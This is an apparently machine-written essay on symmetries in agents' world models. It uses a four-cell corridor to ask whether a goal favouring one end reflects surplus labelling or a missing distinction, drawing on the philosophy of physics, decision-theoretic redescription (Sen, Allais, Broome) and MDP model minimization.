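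In the corridor example (worked out here), merging symmetric cells leaves two states, E for the two ends and M for the two middle cells. The action "move" always takes E to M, and takes M to E or back to M with probability ½ each. This two-state model predicts the agent's percepts exactly as well as the four-cell one. But M is its own neighbour, which no cell in the corridor is. Ismael and van Fraassen object more generally that if x stands in some relation to y but not to itself, then x and y are two things, even if no description tells them apart. They also repeat an example that Kit Fine suggested to Belot. The whole numbers and the fractions, each in their usual order, are very different structures, yet merging symmetric positions reduces each to a single point.

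The first premise therefore needs to be split into two claims. Which end is numbered 4 is a matter of representation, but this does not mean that the corridor has only one end. Ismael and van Fraassen discuss a theory on which there are exactly two objects, one red and one black. One can call the red object *a* and the black one *b*, or the reverse. They prefer to treat these as two descriptions of one world that differ arbitrarily in their labels, and that world still contains two objects. Similarly, numbering a corridor from the west or from the east gives two descriptions of one corridor with two ends.

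Whether the agent wants a number or an end then depends on whether anything ties the number to one of the ends. A designer who counted the cells from the door has tied it to an end, but nothing does so in a model the agent learned from its percepts alone, because those percepts fit both ways of numbering equally well. The first premise, that "cell 4" does not refer to one end rather than the other, is about right for such a model.

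### What counts as observable

The argument also depends on a list of qualities, and somebody has to draw it up. Dasgupta's version, as Fletcher reports it, goes like this:

1. Certain laws are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. Some feature varies under the symmetries of those laws.
3. So nobody can detect the feature.
4. So the feature is not real, because other things being equal we should do without structure that nobody can detect.

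The step from 2 to 3 fails unless a symmetry preserves observations as well as laws. Dasgupta therefore builds observations into the definition of a symmetry. Each model, together with a standpoint inside it, determines which observation sentences are correct, and a symmetry must not change which ones are. He also insists that we must be able to settle what is observable before we settle what is real, because people often use symmetries to work out which physical features fix the observations. Using those same features to define the symmetries would be circular.

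Fletcher accepts the form of the argument but doubts that a neutral list of observation sentences is possible. The sentence "My only firecracker went off at event *p*" becomes false under any transformation that moves *p* to another point of spacetime, so if it counts as an observation sentence, hardly any symmetries are left. Excluding it requires already assuming that nobody can perceive the identity of a spacetime point, which is close to what the argument was supposed to show. Fletcher adds that the symmetries physicists find may all be approximate. If so, a sufficiently fine instrument would distinguish any two states, and Dasgupta's definition would leave only the trivial symmetry.

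Fletcher's alternative is to revise the theory and the list of observables in light of each other. Physicists begin with a provisional version of both, work out the symmetries, trim the theory where they can do so without losing anything, and return to the list when an experiment or a new argument requires it. This is still somewhat circular, but it is open to correction from outside. For example, until 1956 physicists commonly supposed that no experiment could reveal an absolute difference between left and right. Then C. S. Wu and her colleagues found one in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60, so anyone who had removed handedness from physics would have had to restore it.

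A finite state model avoids the circularity because its output matrix specifies what the agent perceives in each state. The problem returns when a designer asks whether the matrix lists everything that matters. The agent's case is also weaker than the physicist's in one respect, because nobody can detect morce, while the output matrix describes only one agent's sensors. A person with a lantern might be able to tell the two ends of the corridor apart.

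### What a symmetry licenses

Even if the states stand for whole situations and the list of percepts is complete, philosophers disagree about what a symmetry allows us to conclude. Interpretationalists hold that we may immediately treat symmetry-related models as representing the same situation. Motivationalists hold that a symmetry only gives us a reason to look for an account of what the models have in common, and that we should not identify them until we have one. Moller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, defended the more cautious, motivationalist view. He argued that if a quantity varies under a theory's symmetries, we have a motive to avoid commitment to it, but not a sufficient basis for denying that the theory is committed to it. Martens and Read (2020), in *Sophistry about symmetries?*, note that some interpretationalists allow exceptions, and that some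 motivationalists would refuse to identify the models even with such an account if other considerations, such as a loss of explanation, counted against doing so.

The history of absolute velocity illustrates this caution. According to *The Epistemology of Equivalence* (Ehrenfels, 2025), Leibniz and other critics of Newton held that only the relative distances between bodies were real. They could not construct a theory from those distances that matched Newton's predictions, and Newton's rotating bucket seemed to show that nobody could. A satisfactory account came only centuries later, with a conception of spacetime in which bodies have relative velocities but no absolute ones. Until then, someone who denied absolute velocity had the right predictions but no account of the world that explained them. According to Jacobs, John Earman called a position like interpretationalism a "cheap instrumentalist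 rip-off" in 1989.

Motivationalists present this as a dilemma. Either interpretationalists do not say what the world is like, and so treat the theory as a mere instrument for prediction, or they assume that an account exists before anybody has found it. Luc replied in 2023 that a belief in equivalence can be provisional. One can start from the belief that the models are equivalent, look for the account, and become less confident or change one's mind if the search fails. Luc thinks this starting point is reasonable because it posits fewer differences, and because somebody has eventually found an account for every well-understood theory so far. Luc adds that treating the models as different is also a commitment, and is no more modest than treating them as the same.

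Ehrenfels concedes that the pressure to identify symmetry-related models varies from case to case, and that for some symmetries a tentative belief in equivalence may be the right response. But he knows of no case where the symmetry alone is a compelling reason to believe the models are equivalent. In one of his examples, from Newtonian gravitation, multiplying all distances by λ, all masses by μ and all durations by τ, with λ³ = μτ², turns every solution into another solution. Such a contrived symmetry could easily look like a coincidence, and it was far from obvious how to write a theory without it, although Ehrenfels believes he can. Structure that seems unnecessary can also turn out to be useful later. The vector potential is often regarded as surplus in classical electromagnetism, but it is arguably indispensable in quantum mechanics.

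For a finite state model, the motivationalist's demand seems easy to satisfy, because merging each orbit into a single state always gives a smaller model that predicts the same percepts (this result is also derived here). The dispute is then about what the smaller model leaves out. An agent that knows it began at one end of the four-cell corridor can plan to cross to the other. The model with only E and M can't represent that plan, because it merges the two ends into one state.

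Neil Dewar describes this choice as one between reduction and sophistication. To reduce a theory is to rewrite it using only what its symmetries leave unchanged. To sophisticate it is to keep the richer models but treat those related by a symmetry as equivalent. Dewar's example is a theory on which every glove is either left-handed or right-handed and none is both. Exchanging the words "left" and "right" is a symmetry, so the reduced theory has only the relation "is of the same hand as". Bradley and Weatherall think the distinction is not important for physical theories, but they make a point about the gloves that applies directly to goals: the reduced theory has no way to express which gloves are left-handed. That may matter if "left-handed" already has a meaning outside the theory, as it would for somebody who has lost a left glove. To conclude from a symmetry that a theory contains something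 redundant, one also needs a view about which facts the theory ought to be able to express.

Other recent work also makes it hard to identify redundancy from a single model. March and Read (2025) propose in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?* that reduction and sophistication are relations between theories, not properties of a single theory. Jacobs and March (2025) argue in *Kinematical Equivalence and Cosmic Conspiracies* that reduced and sophisticated theories are not equivalent, because they differ in what they treat as possible before the laws are applied. Jacobs and March say this difference is why only the sophisticated theories can explain certain facts that would otherwise look like conspiracies of nature.

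Caspar Jacobs, as Luc reports, argued that one can accept that two models represent the same situation without accepting that whatever varies between them is unreal. The corridor shows why this matters for a utility function (the application is again worked out here). Consider the corridor with the goal of standing in cell 4, and the same corridor with the goal of standing in cell 1. Reflection turns each into the other, so suppose that they are two descriptions of one agent. Both descriptions still agree that the agent wants exactly one of the ends, whereas under Ū it wants both equally. Dropping the asymmetric part of the utility thus removes something on which the two descriptions agree, and their equivalence does not imply that the agent should drop it.

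This reply helps less than it may seem to. As the previous section showed, an agent that wants one particular end would pay for a lamp that lit up only there, and an agent with utility Ū would not. But if nothing ties the number 4 to either end, nobody could build the lamp, because nothing would determine where to put it. The agent would prefer one end to the other, but there would be no fact about which end it preferred.

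### Should a goal ignore what a model treats as alike?

The second premise resembles a principle that moral philosophers call universalizability. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's version (*Universalizability*, 1979), the value of a thing does not depend on which individual it is, so two things that are exactly alike in all their qualities and relations must be equally good. If the ends of the corridor are exactly alike, standing at one is as good as standing at the other.

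Rabinowicz discusses a dilemma for principles of this kind. If they cover only things that are exactly similar, they never apply, because no two real things or situations are exactly similar. They can instead cover things that are similar in relevant respects, but then somebody must say which respects are relevant. Without a criterion for relevance, almost any preference could pass, because the agent could declare that being cell 4 is relevant.

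World models change the first half of the dilemma because they can contain exactly similar states. States in the same orbit agree on everything that can be expressed in the model's terms, so the principle applies to them. But if the model omits something that bears on value, two states can be exactly alike in the model and still differ in a relevant respect. We therefore still need a criterion of relevance, now to decide what the model should contain.

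A model built for prediction is unlikely to contain everything of value. Ismael and van Fraassen remark that whether structure is superfluous depends on one's interests. A part that contributes nothing to a sowing machine's sowing may be just what an antique collector is looking for. A difference between states can likewise matter even if it doesn't help the agent predict its percepts. Suppose that somebody asleep at one end of the corridor needs guarding, and that the agent's sensors never register the sleeper. Where the agent should stand then depends on something it cannot detect. How finely an agent should distinguish outcomes in such cases is a question for the second reading, that the model lacks a distinction.

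The three-step argument relies on two senses of "differ only in representation". The phrase can mean that a difference adds nothing to the agent's predictions. In that sense the first premise is true of the corridor, but the second is doubtful, because people care about what happens after they die, though they will never perceive it. The phrase can also mean that the difference corresponds to nothing real. The second premise is then hard to deny, but the symmetry no longer establishes the first. The argument works only where both senses apply, as they do to morce and to a cell number that nothing ties to a place.

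One could try to close the gap by denying that there are real differences nobody can detect. Moller-Nielsen sees nothing absurd in such differences. Luc answers that a scientific realist has as much reason as a sceptic to distrust them. This disagreement matters less for an agent's goal than it does in physics. Anyone with better sensors than the agent can easily detect the sleeper, so even someone who rejects undetectable facts can allow the agent to care which end it guards.

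Finding surplus structure in a goal is also no reason to remove it from the model. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) cites work on how redundant structure can contribute to explanation and help keep a theory local, so that causes act only on their surroundings. The numbers on the cells are useful for a simpler reason, which is that writing down a transition matrix requires putting the states in some order. A designer can keep the numbers and still make sure that the agent's utility does not depend on them.

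### Tests for surplus structure

The most direct test is to relabel the states and see whether the preference follows the label. The tester must tell the agent where it starts, because an agent that doesn't know which end it is at behaves the same whichever end it wants. Suppose the corridor's cells are numbered from west to east, and the agent starts at the west end with plenty of time. It believes it is in cell 1 and wants cell 4, so it crosses. The tester then numbers the cells from the east, so that the west end becomes cell 4, and reruns whatever process gave the agent its goal. The agent will stay where it is if the goal follows the number, and will cross as before if the goal follows something about the east end.

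The tester should relabel the states but not the utility function. Replacing U by UP⁻¹ as well would change only the notation, so every agent would behave as before, including one whose goal came from the number. The tester should also run both the original and the relabelled setups several times, and check whether relabelling changes how often the agent crosses. If the goal came through a translation map, a search with a random starting point may pick the west end one time and the east end the next, even with the same numbering.

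A relabelling that is not a symmetry can tell the tester more about the agent's goal. If the tester swaps only the numbers 3 and 4, an agent whose goal is the row (0, 0, 0, 1) will head for a middle cell, while an agent that learned to seek an end, whatever its number, will still head for an end.

For a goal that someone wrote by hand, the test shows how the program picks out a state but not why the programmer chose it. A line of code that gives value 1 to the fourth entry will always follow the number, so it is more useful to consider what the programmer would do after the renumbering. A programmer who changed the line to (1, 0, 0, 0) was using the number to refer to the east end, and has a reason for preferring that end which the model may not contain. If the programmer saw no need to change the line, either they did not care which end the agent chose, which would point to a specification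 error, or they were attached to the number itself.

Another test is whether any possible observation would separate the states. This has to include observations from sensors the agent lacks, because by the definition of a symmetry its present percepts cannot separate them. If a thermometer would read differently at the two ends of the corridor, or a camera would find something at only one of them, the states stand for situations that really differ, and the preference may depend on the difference. If no such observation is known, that supports the surplus reading only as far as the current list of possible observations can be trusted. Before 1956, a physicist would have said with confidence that no observation could distinguish left from right. Finding a difference is not conclusive either, because every real corridor has a scuff on the floor somewhere, and a goal that came from the numbering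 of the states is no better justified because a camera could detect it.

It therefore also helps to ask whether the holder of the goal can restate it without the label. As the previous section showed, no formula in the model's own terms picks out cell 4 alone, so a successful restatement has to add something the model leaves out. "The end where the sleeper is" does this, as does "the end where I did not begin" if the agent remembers its start. "The end marked 4 on the plan" does not, unless the number is also painted on the wall, where a camera could read it.

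It is also not enough to say that the preferred end has an identity beyond its qualities and relations. Ismael and van Fraassen consider this move for the red and black objects and find that it only postpones the problem. If transformations need not preserve these identities, we can permute them as easily as the names, and the same question arises about the result. If every transformation must preserve them, only the trivial transformation is left, and no model has any symmetries to test. Someone who wants that particular end, and can say nothing more about it, may have a brute asymmetry, a preference that rests on no further fact and no mistake. If the person can point to the end, the relabelling test can at least distinguish this preference from an attachment to the number.

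## The second reading: the model lacks a distinction

On the second reading, the two ends of the corridor really differ, as in the example of the sleeper at one end. The agent's utility depends on the difference, but the model omits it. The remedy is a refinement, which adds the missing distinction to the model. Cell 4 then has a description that cell 1 lacks, so a goal that uses it no longer breaks a symmetry.

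This reading is charitable to the agent and easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a distinction to fit a preference. Decision theorists have argued about the same problem for decades. They often defend a choice that looks irrational by describing its outcomes in more detail, and critics reply that this defence would excuse any choice.

### What a model can leave out

A model may omit a variable that would improve its predictions. Suppose the corridor's floor slopes down towards cell 4, so that "move" takes the agent downhill from a middle cell with probability 0.6 instead of ½. An agent that leaves the lower end is back there after two moves with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the upper end. Given time, the agent could therefore learn from its percepts which end is which, and "the lower end" would pick out cell 4. Omissions of this kind are the easiest to notice because they make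 the agent's predictions wrong.

Other omissions concern history, or how a state relates to something outside it. "The end where I did not begin" is one example. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) describes another, in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal needs and equal rights to treatment. Most people think it is better to draw lots than simply to give the kidney to one of them. But if utility depends only on who gets the kidney, the value of a fair lottery is the average of the values of the two outcomes, so it cannot be higher than both. This description of the outcomes leaves out that the loser had a chance. To include that, a state has to record how it came about, or what else could have happened.

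Finally, a fact may affect value and nothing else in the model, as with the sleeper whom the agent's sensors never register. Adding detail to the states is not enough in this case. Let F = (0, 0, 0, 1) be a row that marks the sleeper's cell. F affects no transition and no percept, so reflection still satisfies both matrix conditions. The refined model has to include F in its structure, so that symmetries must also satisfy FP⁻¹ = F. Reflection fails this condition, and the goal of standing in cell 4 is then invariant. (The construction is worked out here.) The agent's percepts could not confirm F, so the evidence for it must come from someone else.

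A feature can also matter only as a sign of something else. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu's *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009) discusses a restaurant customer invented by Luce and Raiffa in 1957. Offered steak or fish, he orders fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, he switches to steak. He doesn't want snails, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak. He cares about the quality of the steak, and the longer menu is evidence of it.

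A cell number can work like the snails. If builders always number corridors towards the charging point, an agent may learn to head for the highest number. In the relabelling test, its preference would then follow the number. This would look like surplus structure, although the agent values the number only as a sign of the charger.

### Sen's polite guest

In the restaurant, the customer's concern can be stated without mentioning the menu. Amartya Sen's best-known example is different in this respect. It appears in Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, and Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, use it as their simplest case:

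1. A guest who chooses first may take one of three pieces of cake, x, y or z, in increasing order of size. She takes y.
2. On another occasion only x and y are on offer, and she takes x.
3. The first choice ranks y above x and the second ranks x above y, so no single ranking of the pieces produces both.
4. The two choices also violate the contraction property, by which an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it.
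5. The guest is being polite. She avoids the largest piece and takes the second-largest, which is y on the first occasion and x on the second.

Her two choices were the same if we describe them by rank. The description by size left out how each piece compared with the others on the plate, which was what she cared about.

Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. He was not trying to rescue the contraction property. If his conclusion is right, we can't tell from an agent's matrices and utility function alone whether an asymmetry is a mistake.

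### Allais's lotteries and the zero with regret

The French economist Maurice Allais posed a harder case in 1953. A later version uses an urn with 100 numbered balls, one of which determines the prize, in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses first between p₁ and q₁, then between p₂ and q₂. Allais thought it reasonable to take p₁, which makes the agent rich for certain, and then q₂, because q₂ has a much larger prize than p₂ and nearly the same chance of yielding nothing.

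No utility function u for money yields both choices. Preferring p₁ to q₁ means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring q₂ to p₂ means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

which simplifies to the opposite inequality. The table makes the conflict visible. Within each pair, balls 12–100 pay the same whichever option the agent picks. By Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the agent should ignore that column, and without it the two choices are identical.

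The usual redescription distinguishes the two zeros under ball 11. An agent who took q₁ and drew ball 11 would regret turning down a guaranteed fortune. After q₂, the agent would regret the same draw less, since most balls would have paid nothing under either choice. The first zero therefore becomes "0 with regret" and the second "0 without regret". The two outcomes may now have different utilities, which removes the contradiction.

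### How far the precedent carries over

No utility function over the original outcomes explains the choices of Sen's guest or Allais's gambler. Each breaks an axiom, which a decision theorist can take as a sign that the description is too coarse. The agent that wants cell 4 does have a utility function, (0, 0, 0, 1), and maximises its expected value without violating any axiom, so no broken axiom forces anyone to refine the corridor model.

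The descriptions also fall short in different ways. "A piece of size y" covers two situations that the guest treats differently. The corridor model already has separate names for cells 1 and 4, but the cells play the same role in it, so they differ only in name.

The cases are more alike if we describe a state only by its orbit, as "an end" or "a middle cell". Standing at an end is then sometimes worth 1 and sometimes worth 0, just as y is sometimes the polite piece and sometimes the greedy one. But anyone who uses this comparison still has to argue that the orbit is the right coarse description. That amounts to arguing that the model contains everything relevant to value, which a defender of the second reading denies.

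### Redescription without limits

Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky's 1975 version of the objection was that if nothing limits how people may interpret outcomes, every choice satisfies the axioms, so the theory can't be used to describe choices or to guide them.

John Broome's example of Maurice, which Filipović (2024) discusses in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how the problem arises. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences are circular. He can remove the circularity by distinguishing staying at home as a coward from staying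 at home when mountaineering wasn't an option. His ranking, from best to worst, is then: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

That seems fair to Maurice, but the same method can make anyone's cyclic preferences consistent. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. Filipović applies this to Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return, but who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because of how he happens to feel about each pairing. Splitting the options makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's.

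One can go further and include the whole menu in the description of each option, as in "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no choice can then violate any of the standard consistency conditions, because different menus never share an option and so there are no choices to check against each other.

World models have an exact counterpart (worked here). The row F that marked the sleeper's cell could contain any numbers, so a designer could set F = U, which amounts to adding a variable called "desirability" with the utility's own values. U would then pass the invariance test automatically, as it does when the definition of a symmetry includes the reward, but the added variable would explain nothing.

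### Principles of individuation

Philosophers have tried to limit redescription with rules for when two outcomes count as different. Baccelli and Mongin discuss three, following a classification by Lara Buchak:

- Individuation by justifiers, from Broome: two outcomes count as different exactly when something about them could justify a preference for one over the other.
- Individuation by actual preferences, which Buchak drew from James Dreier: they are different if and only if the agent does prefer one to the other.
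- Individuation by properties, which Buchak drew from Philip Pettit: they are different if and only if they differ in a property that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

Under Johan Gustafsson's variant of Broome's rule, outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Broome's rule merges outcomes so unlike each other that rationality would forbid both a preference and indifference between them, whereas Gustafsson's variant keeps them apart.

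Justifiers separate the easy cases well. Cowardice seems to be a reason to think worse of staying at home, while an arbitrary feeling about Fiat doesn't seem to be a reason to think worse of Fiat. In the corridor, a sleeper who needs guarding is a justifier, but a cell number isn't. However, applying the rule requires a theory of which preferences are rational, much as applying universalizability required a criterion of relevance. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice, if he stayed in, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. Whether silliness is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, and that is hard to settle without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings as different.

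Dreier had another objection, which matters more for diagnosis. A good reason for a preference is not necessarily the agent's reason. Finding a sleeper at cell 4 doesn't show that the agent's goal has anything to do with sleepers.

Actual preferences are useless as a test here, because any utility that gives cells 1 and 4 different values passes automatically. Dreier would therefore have Maurice imagine a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and the guilt-free evening at home he would have had if the alternative were Rome. If Maurice prefers the evening at home, the cycle comes from his dislike of cowardice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home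 makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home in any case, so she fails Dreier's test, though she seems no less reasonable than Maurice. The test works only if it targets the comparison in which the special feature arises, so the tester must already have a good guess at the agent's reason. Filipović adds that Herb could easily have the imaginary preferences that the test requires.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's properties add much, since the properties an agent desires are just its reasons for its preferences. But properties have one clear advantage for a world model, because the same property can occur in more than one state. An agent that wants cell 4 because it has a charging point should also be drawn to a second charging point elsewhere, which would not follow from a bare preference for cell 4.

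### Asking a redescription for a theory

Baccelli and Mongin argue that these principles miss the main faults of redescription by taking each proposal as it stands. They make three complaints.

The first complaint is that the redescription is incomplete. The Allais redescription includes regret only for ball 11, but an agent who took p₁ and drew ball 5 would also regret missing the 500 million. The second is that it is logically trivial. Once the two zeros differ, the sure-thing principle has no bearing on Allais's choices, so it permits them without explaining them. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription under which the principle and one of the choices together imply the other choice. The third is that redescribers tend to ignore the detailed accounts of regret and disappointment that decision theorists have developed. The proposed remedy for all three is to develop a redescription with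 the tools of decision theory and check whether it still reconciles the choices with the principle.

One standard regret rule does not distinguish the two zeros that the redescription labelled differently. It compares each prize with the best prize available for the same ball, and selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. In both of Allais's pairs, the p option risks a regret of u(500) − u(100), on balls 1–10, and the q option risks u(100) − u(0), on ball 11. Since these regrets are the same in both pairs, an agent following the rule must take both p options or both q options, unless the two regrets are equal. Some versions of regret theory do recover Allais's choices, but only by treating the draws for the two options as independent, which the single urn rules out.

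Disappointment compares a prize with the average payout of the same option, which is 100 for p₁, 139 for q₁, 11 for p₂ and 50 for q₂. Baccelli and Mongin say that a very cautious agent, who judges each option by its worst result, would then choose as Allais did. But under their formula this agent would take p₂ over q₂, because the worst result of both is 0 and the agent expected only 11 from p₂ but 50 from q₂. An agent who instead weights the results by their probabilities can choose as Allais did. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 2, and that 0.2 is deducted from any result below the option's average. Then p₁ is worth 1 and q₁ 0.91, while p₂ is worth −0.068 and q₂ 0.02, so the agent takes p₁ and q₂. (These values were calculated for this report.) Baccelli and Mongin are still right that a rule of this kind explains the choices by letting the value of one ball's prize depend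 on the prizes for other balls, which the sure-thing principle forbids.

Baccelli and Mongin are arguably too critical of redescribing the polite guest's options. They say the redescription saves the contraction property only vacuously, because neither of the redescribed sets contains the other. This is true if each option specifies who gets which piece. But if the options are ranks, {second-largest, largest} is a subset of {smallest, second-largest, largest}. The guest takes the second-largest piece from the larger set, so the contraction property requires her to take it from the smaller one, and she does. The redescribed principle therefore implies her choice from the smaller set, which is what Baccelli and Mongin asked for.

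Bradley and Stefánsson also partly meet the demand. They start from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the possible worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities. They add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. The resulting theory covers both Allais's gambler, who minds having passed up a guaranteed fortune, and the people who want a lottery for the kidney. The drawback is that neither preference maximises expected utility in the narrower sense, and Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require anyone to do so.

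Baccelli and Mongin's own example of a successful redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes. In a simplified version of Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn contains one red ball and two others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities to the colours supports both bets. Later theorists separated uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about which ball is drawn, and built theories from which Ellsberg's choices follow. This suggests that someone refining a world model should add a distinction to the transitions and percepts if it affects them, and not just to the utility function.

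### Does redescription need limits?

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that there is no limit on redescribing outcomes, or at least that no limit worth having is correct. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference, and who chooses x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's or Gustafsson's rule, the person's utility function cannot distinguish x from y, so paying for x counts as a failure to maximise utility. Schwarz finds that unhelpful, because he thinks the desire for x is irrational but the person is still doing what serves it.

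Schwarz would let outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, for instance by treating them as complete possible worlds. Any behaviour is then compatible with expected utility theory. He accepts this because he takes the theory to be about how goals and beliefs bear on action, whatever the goals are. An economist who wants to derive laws of supply and demand needs a narrower notion of an outcome. Schwarz considers the dispute between supporters of the broad and narrow notions largely verbal.

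He seems right about what a utility function should record. If an agent wants cell 4, then (0, 0, 0, 1) describes its preference correctly and (½, 0, 0, ½) does not, however odd the preference is. But in a diagnosis we also have to explain the preference and decide whether the model should change. If redescription were unlimited, we would always conclude that the model lacks a distinction, even when the agent's designer had typed a 1 in the wrong place.

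Bhattacharyya and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that an observer who sees inconsistent choices should not conclude that the agent is irrational, because no list of the agent's possible concerns is ever complete, but should not assume that a hidden concern must explain the choices either. Likewise, an asymmetric utility alone does not show that the utility is mistaken or that the model lacks a distinction.

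Filipović presents a dilemma about how to limit redescription. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes count as distinct, almost any distinction is allowed, because the same interests also rank the outcomes. If something else determines this, we need a separate theory of what is worth caring about. Filipović would rather give up fine redescription and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. For diagnosis, we can treat a proposed distinction as a hypothesis about the agent and its surroundings, and test it without first settling which preferences are rational.

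### Tests for a proposed distinction

A tester needs a candidate distinction, from either a person or a search algorithm, and should be able to state it without mentioning the preference. "The end with the charging point" passes, while "the better end" and "cell 4" fail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply a similar standard to politeness. Taking the only pear on a tray may be as rude as taking a pear after the hostess has said that the apples come from her own trees, but they classify these as different choices because their descriptive features differ. "0 with regret" is a borderline case, since regret is a real feeling that people can report, but the label is added only where it is needed to explain Allais's choices.

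It also matters whether the agent recognises the distinction. Baccelli and Mongin separate the question of whether the agent can tell the outcomes apart from the question of whether it ranks them as the theorist supposes. A guest may know what politeness requires and take the largest piece anyway. It is reasonable to ask her about the distinction, but someone facing Allais's lotteries may not understand a question about two kinds of zero. An agent whose only percepts are "end" and "middle" cannot report a sleeper, so the tester would have to ask the designer or examine the process that gave the agent its goal.

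A more reliable method reverses the relabelling test by moving the feature and leaving the numbers alone. Suppose the tester moves the charging point from cell 4 to cell 1 and makes sure that the agent, or whoever sets its goal, knows. If the preference shifts to cell 1, it was about the charger. The test also identifies the agent that used high numbers as a sign of a charger, because it no longer needs the number once it knows where the charger is.

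A genuine distinction should predict preferences in new cases. Politeness predicts that the guest will take the second-largest of five pieces. The charger predicts that an agent will be indifferent between the ends if both have a charger, and will prefer cell 2 if the only charger is there. Defining each option to include its whole menu predicts nothing, because every new menu then creates new options, and the old choices give no information about them.

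The distinction should also apply consistently throughout the model. If charging matters, the battery must run down, so the refined model needs a battery level in its states and transitions that change it. The value of the charging point should then depend on how much charge the agent has left. A charging point that only raises the utility of cell 4 would be as incomplete as regret that applies only to ball 11. The sleeper has fewer consequences, but the agent's preference for that end should still disappear if the sleeper wakes up and leaves. If the preference persists, the agent was not guarding anyone, and the sleeper is no reason to refine the model.

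## Procedures that locate a missing distinction

The tests for a missing distinction require a candidate distinction, which a tester may not have. Several reinforcement learning procedures could help find one, though most of their inventors wanted faster learning, not diagnosis.

Much of this work uses Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent sees the state directly, so there is no output matrix. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its full amount. The sum of discounted future rewards is the return. To treat the corridor this way, let the agent see its cell and let its reward at each step be U of that cell. (All the calculations for the corridor below are worked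 here.)

### Splitting blocks of states

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to shrink planning problems by merging states that behave alike. Their algorithm takes the full process as input and sorts its states into blocks:

1. Put two states in the same block if every action earns the same reward in both.
2. Look for a block C, a block B and an action that takes some states of C into B with a higher probability than others.
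3. Split C into the largest groups whose states all have the same probability of landing in B.
4. Repeat until no block needs splitting.

The output is the coarsest grouping of states that respects both the rewards and the dynamics. Dean and Givan prove that this grouping is unique, so the order of the splits does not matter. They also prove that an optimal policy for the merged process gives an optimal policy for the original.

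In the corridor with U = (0, 0, 0, 1), step 1 produces the blocks {4} and {1, 2, 3}. "Move" takes the agent into {4} with probability ½ from cell 3, but never from cell 1 or 2, so cell 3 splits off. "Move" also takes the agent into the new block {3} with probability ½ from cell 2, but never from cell 1, so cells 1 and 2 separate, leaving each cell in its own block. With the orbit average Ū = (½, 0, 0, ½), step 1 produces {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and neither block splits further. The result is the earlier two-state model, with one state for the ends and one for the middle.

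The comparison shows that the asymmetric part of U requires four states where two would otherwise be enough. The order of the splits also shows where the distinction is missing. U itself separates only cell 4 from the rest, and cells 2 and 3 are separated because one of them is next to cell 4. A tester who wants to know what the model is missing therefore needs to compare only the two end cells.

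The algorithm can also start from the percepts instead of the rewards and find the coarsest grouping of states into blocks that predicts the percepts. A tester can then check whether U gives every state in a block the same value. This test is stricter than invariance under symmetries. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) gives the example of a grid whose top row is all goal cells. From any cell in a lower row, moving up brings the agent one step closer to a goal and moving sideways doesn't change the distance, so Dean and Givan's method merges each row into one block. But if the actions keep their names, the grid has only the trivial symmetry, because the columns differ in how many moves east the agent can make before it hits the wall. If the agent perceives only whether it is in the top row, a preference for the third column would pass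 the invariance test but fail this one.

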